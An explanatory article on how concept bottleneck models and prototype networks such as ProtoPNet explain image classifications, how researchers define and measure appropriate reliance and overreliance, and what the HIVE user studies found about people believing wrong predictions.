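# Overtrust in AI predictions shown with concept and prototype explanations

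## What concept and prototype explanations show, and why they were expected to guide trust

Concept explanations and prototype explanations are two ways to justify a prediction from an image or text classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A concept explanation names features the model detected, such as "striped chest". A prototype explanation shows examples from the training data, or parts of them, that resemble the new case. Both belong to explainable AI, research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to users. Much of the interest in them comes from the hope that people who can see the reasons for a prediction will know when to follow it.

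Bird identification has become the usual test case. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort photographs into two species, Le Conte's sparrow and Savannah sparrow. Some participants saw the photograph, a model's predicted species, and six boxes, each naming a feature of the bird. A box was blue if the model had detected the feature and gray if it had not. In the paper's example, the model misses the stripes on a bird's chest and predicts the wrong species.

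A participant looking at such a screen probably cannot name the species, but she can look at the chest. Checking the boxes against the photograph would give her a reason to doubt the label, but she might instead accept it because she takes six tidy boxes as a sign that the model can identify sparrows.

### How a concept bottleneck model reaches its label

The model behind those boxes is a concept bottleneck model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this design from earlier work and named it. A function g takes the input x, here the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list. A second function f takes those values and outputs the label y, so y = f(g(x)). The concept values are the bottleneck because f receives no other information about the photograph.

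Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, to tell apart 200 bird species in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, a set of 11,788 photographs used throughout this literature. Their f was a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results.

A small example with invented weights shows the arithmetic. Take three of the concepts from the sparrow study, with 1 for detected and 0 for not detected, and let the score for "Savannah sparrow" be

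2 × striped chest + 0.5 × white throat − 1.5 × warm-colored chest − 1.

The model outputs "Savannah sparrow" if the score is positive and "Le Conte's sparrow" if it is negative. Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest and a white throat, but g outputs 0 for "striped chest". The score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the model outputs "Le Conte's sparrow". If the user changes "striped chest" from 0 to 1, which researchers call an intervention, the score becomes 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the model outputs the correct species.

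To build the model, developers need training photographs that carry both a species label and concept annotations. They can train g and f separately, one after the other, or jointly, with a setting that determines how much concept errors count relative to label errors. The bottleneck lowers accuracy slightly on birds. The joint model of Koh and colleagues got the species wrong in 19.9 percent of test photographs, against 17.5 percent for a comparable network without concepts. It got individual attributes wrong only 3.1 percent of the time, but with 112 attributes that averages three or four errors per photograph. Some newer versions don't need human annotation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how a language model can write the list of concepts and a second model, which scores how well images match words, can supply the values.

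The user sees only part of what the model computes. The six boxes in the sparrow study show which concepts the model detected, but not how much weight each one carries. A missed chest stripe and a missed crest therefore look equally serious, even if only one of them could change the label. The boxes also do not show how close each detection was to the opposite result, or which pixels produced it.

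Adding numbers to an explanation does not always help users. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The interviewers showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. One user who saw the coefficients in a concept explanation asked whether 1.7 was good.

### How a part-prototype network reaches its label

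A part-prototype network uses pictures to explain its label. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the best-known one, ProtoPNet, for the same 200 bird species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a typical explanation: this bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like that head, from a clay-colored sparrow in the training set, and its wing bars look like those wing bars.

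ProtoPNet first uses an ordinary image network to turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and describe each patch by a long list of numbers. It also stores ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all, each a list of the same length. Late in training, the procedure replaces every prototype with the closest patch from a real training photograph of its species, so the prototype can be displayed as a piece of that photograph.

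For a new photograph, the network measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 patches, and converts it into a similarity score,

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive constant. The score is large when the patch lies close to the prototype and falls toward zero as the distance grows. The network keeps only the best of the 49 scores, which records how strongly that prototype appears anywhere in the image. It then multiplies the 2,000 best scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total.

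Chen and colleagues give scores for a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. Its best-matching patch scored 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. Training begins with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and any other species. With only these two prototypes and the starting weights, the model would choose the clay-colored sparrow, which gets 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447, or about 3.23, over the Brewer's sparrow, which gets 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954, or about −0.53. A later stage of training pushes the negative weights toward zero, so the finished model relies mostly on what a bird resembles rather than what it doesn't. Across six underlying image networks, the prototype design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it raised accuracy with two of them.

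A full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, ten heatmaps marking the matching regions, ten similarity scores with no fixed scale, and ten weights. To reduce this clutter, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed only the matched pairs of image regions in *HIVE*, a set of experiments on whether people can use such explanations.

Even the full version leaves out the prototypes of the other 199 species, so the user can't see how close the runner-up came. It also leaves out the space in which the network measures distance. The user compares two image patches by eye, but the network calculates the score from two lists of numbers.

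### Trust, reliance and confidence

Suppose the woman with the sparrow photograph accepts the predicted species. Her acceptance is separate from her opinion of the model and her confidence in her answer, and studies that treat all three as trust are hard to interpret.

Trust is an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that most later work builds on, define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behavior: the extent to which the model's output changes what a person decides. Confidence, as the word is used here, is how sure a person is of their own decision. (Some authors also use "confidence" for what a trust questionnaire picks up when the participant has nothing at stake.)

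The interviews with Merlin users show that people can trust an app overall without relying on a particular identification. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, found that most of the 20 users thought highly of the app and estimated that it succeeded nine or ten times out of ten. Many of them still checked individual identifications before accepting them. One user who trusted the app would never add a bird to a personal record based only on its sound identification.

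Explanations can change users' confidence without changing their trust in a model or their reliance on it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's predictions, and then with prototype explanations as well. The explanations made the clinicians more confident in their own estimates, but did not significantly change their stated trust in the model or how far its predictions moved their estimates. The explanations would therefore have appeared to matter if the study had measured only confidence, but to have no clear effect if it had measured only trust or only reliance.

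Studies often use "trust" to mean different things. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments. One, on spotting fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and found that explanations raised it. The other, on university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale and found no effect. The results seem contradictory only because both teams used the same word for different measures. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such experiments, notes that self-reported trust is the most common measure, even though self-reports and behavior diverged in several of the experiments. A finding that people "trust" a model more when it comes with explanations may therefore be little evidence of whether they follow its wrong predictions.

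Lee and See conclude that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and that one of the other factors is a person's confidence in their own ability. Operators with little self-confidence tend to rely on the machine. In one study of a navigation aid, its mistakes reduced drivers' trust in it and their use of it more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A participant who has never seen a Le Conte's sparrow is in a similar position to the drivers in the unfamiliar city.

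### The argument that explanations calibrate trust

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, partly by showing the intermediate results of the computation in a form that operators could understand. Concept values are intermediate results of this kind, and prototype matches come close.

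Bogani and colleagues write that researchers still assume concept bottleneck models foster appropriate reliance, because users can spot a concept that the model has wrongly detected or missed. But according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), the idea that explanations calibrate trust is one of the field's false assumptions.

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation shows the model's real reasons.
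2. Wrong predictions come with visibly worse reasons than right ones.
3. Users can see the difference.
4. Users act on what they see.

If all four hold, the missed chest stripe helps the participant catch the error. The gray box shows the value that led to the wrong species, the photograph contradicts it, and she notices the mismatch and rejects the label.

The main appeal of these models is that their explanations give the real reasons for their predictions. Many other explanation methods analyze a finished network from outside and may be mistaken about its reasons. Chen and colleagues stress that ProtoPNet uses its explanations in the classification itself, and in a concept bottleneck model the label depends on the photograph only through the concept values. The explanation could still be wrong if a concept's value did not match its name, for instance if the value for "striped chest" also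 carried information about the background.

An explanation can give a model's real reasons for a prediction without showing whether the prediction is likely to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) states that an explanation has to be sensitive to how uncertain a prediction is if it is to help people judge single predictions. A model could detect every concept correctly and still name the wrong species, because two species share those concepts or because the weights are off. Its explanation would then be accurate and faithful to the model's reasoning, but it would not warn the user of the error. A correct prediction may also come with visible mistakes in its explanation, since an average photograph has three or four wrong attributes.

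Calibrating people's trust also depends mostly on this premise. A percentage that tracked the model's errors would help people decide when to follow the model, even if it came with no reasons, and several Merlin users asked for one.

Seeing the difference takes some skill, though less than the task itself. Koh and colleagues point out that it is easier to say what color a wing is than to name the species. Comparing a patch of feathers with a prototype may be harder, because a user who does not know which details distinguish two sparrows cannot tell which similarities matter. Users can also miss a visible discrepancy because they are not looking for it.

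At first, the evidence for the last premise was mostly what people said they would do. In *Help Me Help the AI*, one user said they would grow skeptical if a concept explanation listed a long beak for a bird without one, and another said they would if a prototype explanation matched regions that did not look alike. These intentions are sensible, and they more or less restate the designers' argument. But the users were discussing mock-ups in an interview and did not have to identify a bird themselves. Someone who notices that the bird has no long beak, but has no idea what the bird is, may still defer to the model.

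Any of the four premises can fail on its own, and one failure is enough to keep the explanation from revealing a wrong prediction. That would make the explanation useless, but not harmful. A participant who cannot tell two sparrows apart has good reason to follow a model that is right eight times out of ten, and she will follow its wrong predictions with or without the boxes. Bogani and colleagues therefore also ran a label-only condition, in which participants saw only the predicted species. Only a difference from that group can be attributed to the explanation.

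## What appropriate reliance is and how to measure it

To compare people who see an explanation with people who see only the label, researchers need a way to score both groups. They mostly count how often people follow the model when they should and when they shouldn't, but they disagree on when people should follow it.

The idea of appropriate reliance comes from research on automation. Lee and See started from misuse and disuse, two kinds of failure that Parasuraman and Riley had described in 1997. Researchers now call these overreliance and underreliance, and appropriate reliance avoids both. One of Lee and See's examples of overreliance was the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of underreliance was paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers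 and so undermined their benefits. But as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance without explicitly defining the appropriate kind.

Lee and See separated calibration from resolution, their term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts every prediction of a model equally may be well calibrated to its average accuracy, but her trust doesn't help her identify which predictions are wrong. Explanations of single predictions are supposed to improve resolution.

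### Right or wrong, better or worse

Most definitions of appropriate reliance depend on whether the model is right. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) defines overreliance as following incorrect advice and underreliance as not following correct advice. These definitions work well for identifying sparrows, because the predicted species is either right or wrong.

It works less well for the age of a fetus, where an estimate can miss by two days and still be excellent. Nicolson and colleagues did not want to pick an arbitrary cutoff, so they compared the model with the clinician's own unaided estimate. In their definition, a clinician relies on the model if her final estimate is closer to the model's than her initial one was. Reliance is warranted if the model's estimate is closer to the true age than her initial estimate. This gives three outcomes:

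- Appropriate reliance: she relied on the model when it was better, or did not rely on it when it wasn't.
- Overreliance: she relied on the model when it was not better.
- Underreliance: she did not rely on the model when it was better.

Suppose the true age is 200 days, the clinician first estimates 180, and the model estimates 212. The model is 12 days off and she is 20 days off, so moving toward 212 is appropriate and staying at 180 is underreliance. If she had first estimated 195, any move toward 212 would be overreliance, even a move to 201, which would leave her one day off instead of five. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends only on whether the model's relative accuracy justified relying on it, not on whether the estimate improved. A better estimate can therefore count as overreliance when the true age lies between the clinician's first estimate and the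 model's.

In a choice between two species, the two definitions give the same result when the user and the model initially disagree, because one of them must be right. The definitions can differ when the user and the model are both initially wrong. Suppose a participant mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's sparrow, the model makes the same mistake, and she keeps her answer. She has overrelied if any answer that matches a wrong prediction counts as overreliance. But the model was no worse than her own judgment and she did not move toward it, so this is not overreliance under the definition that compares the two. The second definition seems to describe her behavior better, since she would have given the same answer without the model.

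### Following a good model when it is wrong

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, describe a harder case. A user is right 60 percent of the time at some task, and the model is right 99.999 percent of the time. She is unsure of an answer and follows the model, which happens to be wrong.

A user who follows a wrong prediction has overrelied if overreliance means following wrong predictions. If it means following a model that does worse than one's own judgment, she has overrelied only if her own answer would have been right. Under either definition, whether she overrelied depends on something she could not have known when she decided.

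Fok and Weld think she acted appropriately. They call the usual definition "outcome-graded" and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. It can also classify identical-looking cases differently. Suppose two loan applications contain the same details and the model predicts that neither borrower will default. If only one borrower defaults, following the model was inappropriate for that application and appropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which means following the model when a person can expect it to do better than they would.

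A user's expectations depend on the information she uses. If she knows only that the model has a better record than she does, she should follow it every time. She would then never overrely in the strategy-graded sense, even when she accepted wrong predictions, but she would also never be more accurate than the model. More information can justify exceptions. For example, Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there.

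An explanation could justify an exception in the same way. If the participant notices that the model missed the bird's chest stripes, following its prediction could be a mistake even by the strategy-graded standard. If nothing in the boxes or the photograph suggests an error, following the model is not a mistake. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, and random errors, which have no pattern.

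Judging users by their strategy is therefore fairer than judging them by outcomes. Explanations should still be judged by outcomes, because designers offer them as a way to catch errors that the model's overall record can't reveal. If people accept just as many wrong predictions with an explanation as without it, the explanation hasn't helped them catch errors, even if everyone behaved sensibly.

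### Measures of reliance

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at only 0.425, which means the questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in that behavior.

The simplest behavioral measure of overreliance is agreement on wrong predictions:

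wrong predictions the user followed / all wrong predictions shown.

Researchers can calculate this measure from final answers alone, but like the correctness-based definition, it counts people who would have made the same mistake without the model. To find out who changed their mind, researchers have to ask for an answer before showing the prediction and then let people revise their answer.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure of that change is the weight of advice:

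(final estimate − initial estimate) / (model's estimate − initial estimate).

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, sees a model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23, she has moved three of the four weeks toward the model, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. Negative values mean she moved away from it, and values above 1 mean she overshot it. The ratio becomes unstable when the initial estimate is close to the model's, so Nicolson and colleagues left out cases in which the two were less than a week apart.

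Weight of advice measures how much people rely on a model, but not whether they should. The clinician in the example scores 0.75 whether the true age is 19 or 24 weeks.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures for choices between categories. Relative AI reliance is the share of correctable mistakes that the user corrects:

cases where the user switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one / cases where the user was first wrong and the model was right.

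Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that the user keeps when the model contradicts them:

cases where the user kept a right answer against the model's wrong one / cases where the user was first right and the model was wrong.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 1 gives a strict measure of overreliance, the share of right answers that people gave up for a wrong prediction.

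Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer already matched the prediction. If someone keeps an answer that the model has confirmed, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, set this approach beside the traditional one for all eight possible sequences:

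| First answer | Model | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
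| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. They analyzed answers from 199 people, who each judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's prediction. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 percent without the highlights and 38.9 percent with them, so the highlights seem to have helped people accept corrections. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 percent without them and 69.5 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But given the uncertainty in those figures, the experiment can't rule out that the highlights raised overreliance by as much as ten percentage points.

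Good scores on these measures do not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with a model that is right only 10 percent of the time. Its explanations let both of them recognize every right prediction, and they solve the remaining cases themselves. Their reliance on the model is practically perfect, but Avery's accuracy rises from 80 percent alone to 82 percent with the model, and Blake's rises from 50 to 55 percent.

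Asking for a first answer may also change the behavior that researchers want to measure. According to Fok and Weld, explanations can anchor people's judgment if they appear before people have formed their own view. Collecting a first answer prevents this anchoring, which can still affect someone who sees the photograph, label and boxes all at once. These experiments may therefore underestimate overreliance in ordinary use.

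Even so, collecting a first answer has become standard. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used two or more steps. Thirteen reported overreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The most common measure was still the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 reported. These counts probably make the field look more careful than it is, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

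The participants and tasks in these experiments are also a limitation. Twenty of the 22 experiments used crowd workers or other laypeople. A separate review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), argues that the research mostly does not replicate realistic decisions. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) objects that clinicians can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. They may adopt part of it, and even a wrong diagnosis may prompt a test that helps the patient. This is a serious objection to accept-or-reject measures in a hospital, but it matters less for an experiment in which participants have to choose between two sparrows.

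### Why overall agreement misleads

The share of all predictions that people follow is easy to calculate, and eight of the 22 experiments reported it. By itself, it does not measure whether people follow the correct ones.

Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 cases, and two users each agree with it 70 times. The first user follows all 70 right predictions and rejects all 30 wrong ones. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction means choosing the right answer, and she is 100 percent accurate. The second user follows 49 right predictions and 21 wrong ones. He gets those 49 cases right, plus the 9 where he rejects a wrong prediction, so he is 58 percent accurate.

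Both users have an agreement rate of 70 percent. But the less accurate user followed 70 percent of the right predictions (49 of 70) and 70 percent of the wrong ones (21 of 30). He could have got the same result, on average, by following a random 70 percent of the predictions. He would have been more accurate, at 70 percent, if he had followed all of them.

Agreement becomes more informative in combination with accuracy. Let m be the model's accuracy on the cases shown, g the user's overall agreement with it, and h the accuracy of the user's final answers. Let a be the share of right predictions the user follows and b the share of wrong ones. Agreement comes from following both kinds of predictions:

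g = m·a + (1 − m)·b.

With two possible answers, the user is right when she follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one:

h = m·a + (1 − m)·(1 − b).

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes a:

g − h = (1 − m)(2b − 1).

Solving for b gives

b = 1/2 + (g − h) / (2(1 − m)).

For the perfect user, b = 1/2 + (0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0. For the other, b = 1/2 + (0.7 − 0.58)/0.6 = 0.7, which matches the 21 wrong predictions out of 30. Readers can use the formula to calculate the share of wrong predictions that people followed when a paper reports only agreement and accuracy. It also implies that if people agree with the model more often than they are right, they follow more than half of its wrong predictions.

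The formula has to use the model's accuracy on the cases in the experiment, which can differ greatly from its usual accuracy. The hotel review model was right 86 percent of the time in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that it was right on half of them. Rounding also matters when the model makes few errors. If m is 0.95, a change of one percentage point in g changes b by ten points. With more than two answers to choose from, a user can reject a wrong prediction and still choose another wrong answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit for b.

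Accuracy can also mislead as a measure of appropriate reliance. Suppose people face a two-way choice, and an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to follow any prediction, right or wrong. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, they gain 7 points of accuracy from its right predictions and lose 3 from its wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by 4 points, even though they accept more errors and are no better at spotting them. Any explanation that makes people more compliant will raise their accuracy like this, as long as the model is right more than half the time.

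### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Suppose the user who followed 21 of the 30 wrong predictions had seen a concept explanation with each one. We could tell from the numbers that he overrelied on the predictions, but not what caused him to do so.

Comparing people who see the label and explanation with people who see only the label isolates the explanation's effect on overreliance. People who work without the model see neither, so if they were the comparison group, any difference could come from the label or the explanation. If the label-only group and the group with explanations both follow 21 of the 30 wrong predictions on average, the explanation made no difference to overreliance. If the group with explanations still follows 21 but the label-only group follows 15, the explanation added 6 errors. If the label-only group follows 27, the explanation prevented 6.

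Apparent benefits need the same comparison. Fok and Weld list three experiments in which people with explanations outperformed both the model and people working alone. But people who saw the predictions with only a confidence score, a number indicating how certain the prediction was, also outperformed both, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

Predictions can cause plenty of overreliance even without explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them. Because they accepted nearly as many errors without explanations, the second figure alone can't show how much overreliance the explanations caused. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with an override rate of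 about 32 to 44 percent with explanations, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

The explanations in that experiment also raised overall appropriate reliance, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. According to the paper, this should not be read as evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between the two kinds.

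In other experiments, the explanation does seem to add to the problem. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several types of explanation with no explanation. People who saw explanations containing examples, which are similar to prototypes, had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation, meaning they were more likely to give up a right answer when the model was wrong. The estimated reduction was between 1.0 and 24.6 percent, so the effect could be large or almost negligible. Attributing any of this reduction to the examples requires the comparison with people who saw no explanation.

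For the comparison to work, participants should be randomly assigned to see the explanations or not, and both groups need the same model, cases and information about the model's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues instead followed the same clinicians through every stage. This accounts for differences between clinicians, but they had all had more practice by the time they saw the explanations. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have grown more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

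Even a well-run comparison with people who see only the label doesn't show which part of an explanation changed people's behavior. Fok and Weld cite research in which the presence of an explanation increased trust, whatever its quality. In the sparrow study, the six boxes might affect people because of the features they name, or because they make the model look thorough. To distinguish these effects, the study would need another group whose boxes turned blue or gray at random.

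## The HIVE experiments: believing wrong predictions and failing to tell them apart

The main experiments on prototype explanations, which Kim and colleagues named HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), measured how often people believe wrong predictions that come with prototypes and whether they can tell those predictions from right ones. The experiments had no group that saw only the labels, so they can't show that explanations cause overtrust. Kim and colleagues write that before HIVE, researchers had often used a few example explanations to argue that a method was interpretable.

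HIVE consisted of 19 studies, each testing one kind of explanation on one task with 50 participants. The participants were crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and most knew little about machine learning. Kim and colleagues wanted explanations that users could understand and use to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

### What participants saw

Two of the four methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, explain predictions with prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, the model checks whether a certain prototype appears in the photograph and follows the matching branch, until it reaches a species.

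The other two methods produce heatmaps, which color the regions of a photograph that mattered for the prediction. GradCAM makes a heatmap for an already trained network. BagNet scores small regions of the photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used.

According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues removed 331 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes. The remaining model correctly classified 79.9 percent of test photographs. Participants saw only the matched pairs of image regions, in random order. ProtoTree was right 81.7 percent of the time, but it had 511 decision nodes and took up to ten steps to reach a species. Participants saw no similarity scores for either model.

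Kim and colleagues also hid the species names, because they wanted to know what people could learn from the explanation alone. Someone who knows what a cardinal looks like could reject the label "cardinal" without looking at the explanation. Participants therefore had to judge whether the model's prediction was correct without knowing which species it had predicted.

Before starting, participants read an everyday-language description of the method and saw explanations of one right and one wrong prediction. They could return to the description at any time.

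### Judging one prediction at a time

In the agreement task, participants judged ten photographs. The model had classified five correctly and five incorrectly, and the order was random. For each photograph, the participant:

1. looked at the photograph and the explanation of a single prediction;
2. rated the similarity of each pair of image regions from 1 to 4, if the explanation used prototypes;
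3. rated the prediction from 1 ("confident prediction is incorrect") to 4 ("confident prediction is correct").

A rating of 3 or 4 means the participant believed the prediction. The table gives the results for photographs of birds. Its last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly and comes from the distinction task, in which participants chose among four predictions.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen among four |
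|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions on average. ProtoPNet did best. Its users believed right predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and gave right predictions an average rating of 3.0 and wrong ones 2.4, which is just below the middle of the scale. With ProtoTree the averages were 2.8 and 2.7, so its explanations barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

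Kim and colleagues checked whether the task's format caused ProtoTree's result. In another version, participants picked the first step in the tree that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8 percent of the predictions correctly, compared with a reported 53.6 percent in the original version, and neither figure was distinguishable from guessing. (The original version's results in the table average 51.6 percent, so the published numbers don't quite match.) Participants did understand decision trees, since they answered 86.5 percent of the questions correctly in a warm-up exercise with a simple tree that classified fruit.

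ProtoTree's prototypes may be harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) describes a small test in which 15 people saw prototypes of everyday objects and animals and guessed which of ten classes they came from. They were right 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55 percent of the time with ProtoTree's. If people can't tell what a prototype depicts, they will struggle to judge whether the model was right to find it in a new photograph.

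### Choosing among four predictions

Kim and colleagues considered the distinction task more important. Participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues expected that having to compare several explanations would make people less inclined to accept whatever the model predicted.

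The four explanations from ProtoPNet were for the four species that the model ranked highest. For ProtoTree, participants saw the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and then made those two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species. They reached the correct species 33.8 percent of the time. Getting each decision right 58 percent of the time would produce the same result, so participants were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a prototype was present.

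ProtoPNet's 54.5 percent is more encouraging, but Kim and colleagues used only photographs that the model had classified correctly in the prototype studies, because the explanations were so complex. They also reduced the number of photographs to four per person for ProtoPNet, but those studies still took about 14 minutes on average, compared with seven for the heatmap methods.

Leaving out the wrong predictions makes the result much harder to interpret. If the model is always right, the species it ranks highest is the correct one, and that species' prototypes will tend to match the photograph best. Participants could then do well by choosing the closest match, but the same strategy could lead them to choose the wrong species when the model is wrong.

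The heatmap studies did include wrong predictions. For those photographs, the four heatmaps were for the model's three highest-ranked species and the correct one. GradCAM users chose the correct species 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, about as often as by guessing. BagNet users chose correctly 45.6 percent of the time when the model was right and 32.0 percent when it was wrong.

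Kim and colleagues also asked these participants which species they thought the model had predicted. When GradCAM's model was wrong, 53.6 percent of the answers identified its prediction, twice as many as identified the correct species. The heatmaps were more useful for identifying the model's prediction than for judging whether it was correct. This may also be why GradCAM has the best score in the last column. Kim and colleagues adjusted the colors of the four heatmaps together, so a more intense heatmap still looked more intense, and participants could pick the strongest one.

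Nobody knows whether ProtoPNet's score would have fallen as far. In the agreement task, ProtoPNet's users had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, while GradCAM's users had very little.

### Similarity ratings and self-rated understanding

Kim and colleagues compared participants' similarity ratings with the models' scores and found almost no relationship for ProtoTree, with a correlation of 0.06.

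Kim and colleagues concluded that people and ProtoPNet judge similarity differently, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between photographs, so they used rank correlations. A negative correlation would indicate agreement between people and the model, presumably because the matches were numbered from the most similar down. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, and neither was statistically significant. But the reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply that each correlation rests on only about ten data points. With so few, the test could easily miss a fairly strong relationship, so the result is compatible with either a large gap between human and model judgments or moderate agreement.

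Participants seem to have used the prototypes as intended. They gave ProtoPNet's prototypes an average similarity rating of 2.9 when they thought the prediction was correct, and about 2 when they thought it was incorrect. Some may have adjusted their ratings to fit a decision they had already made, but the pattern suggests they understood how the model was supposed to work.

Across all 19 studies, participants rated their understanding at 3.7 after reading the description and 3.8 after the task, where 3 means fair and 4 means good. After Kim and colleagues told them their scores, the average fell to 3.5. In the ProtoPNet agreement study, it fell from 4.0 to 3.7. One participant wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!" Several others were also disappointed, and nobody reported doing better than expected.

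Even after seeing their scores, participants were willing to give up accuracy for explanations. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Some said they wanted to be able to check the model's reasoning when it was wrong, which is sensible, but their scores had just shown that they did this poorly.

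### Separating willingness to believe from ability to discriminate

A person can believe many wrong predictions because she believes almost every prediction, or because she cannot tell wrong predictions from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two causes.

Suppose every explanation gives the participant some impression of how well the prototypes match the photograph. Right predictions make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. She believes a prediction whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold. If impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong predictions, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

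d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right predictions she believes, F is the share of wrong predictions she believes, and z converts a share into the point on the standard normal curve that has that share below it. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell the two apart at all. Her willingness to believe is

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A c of 0 means that her threshold lies midway between the two averages. A negative c means that she leans toward believing.

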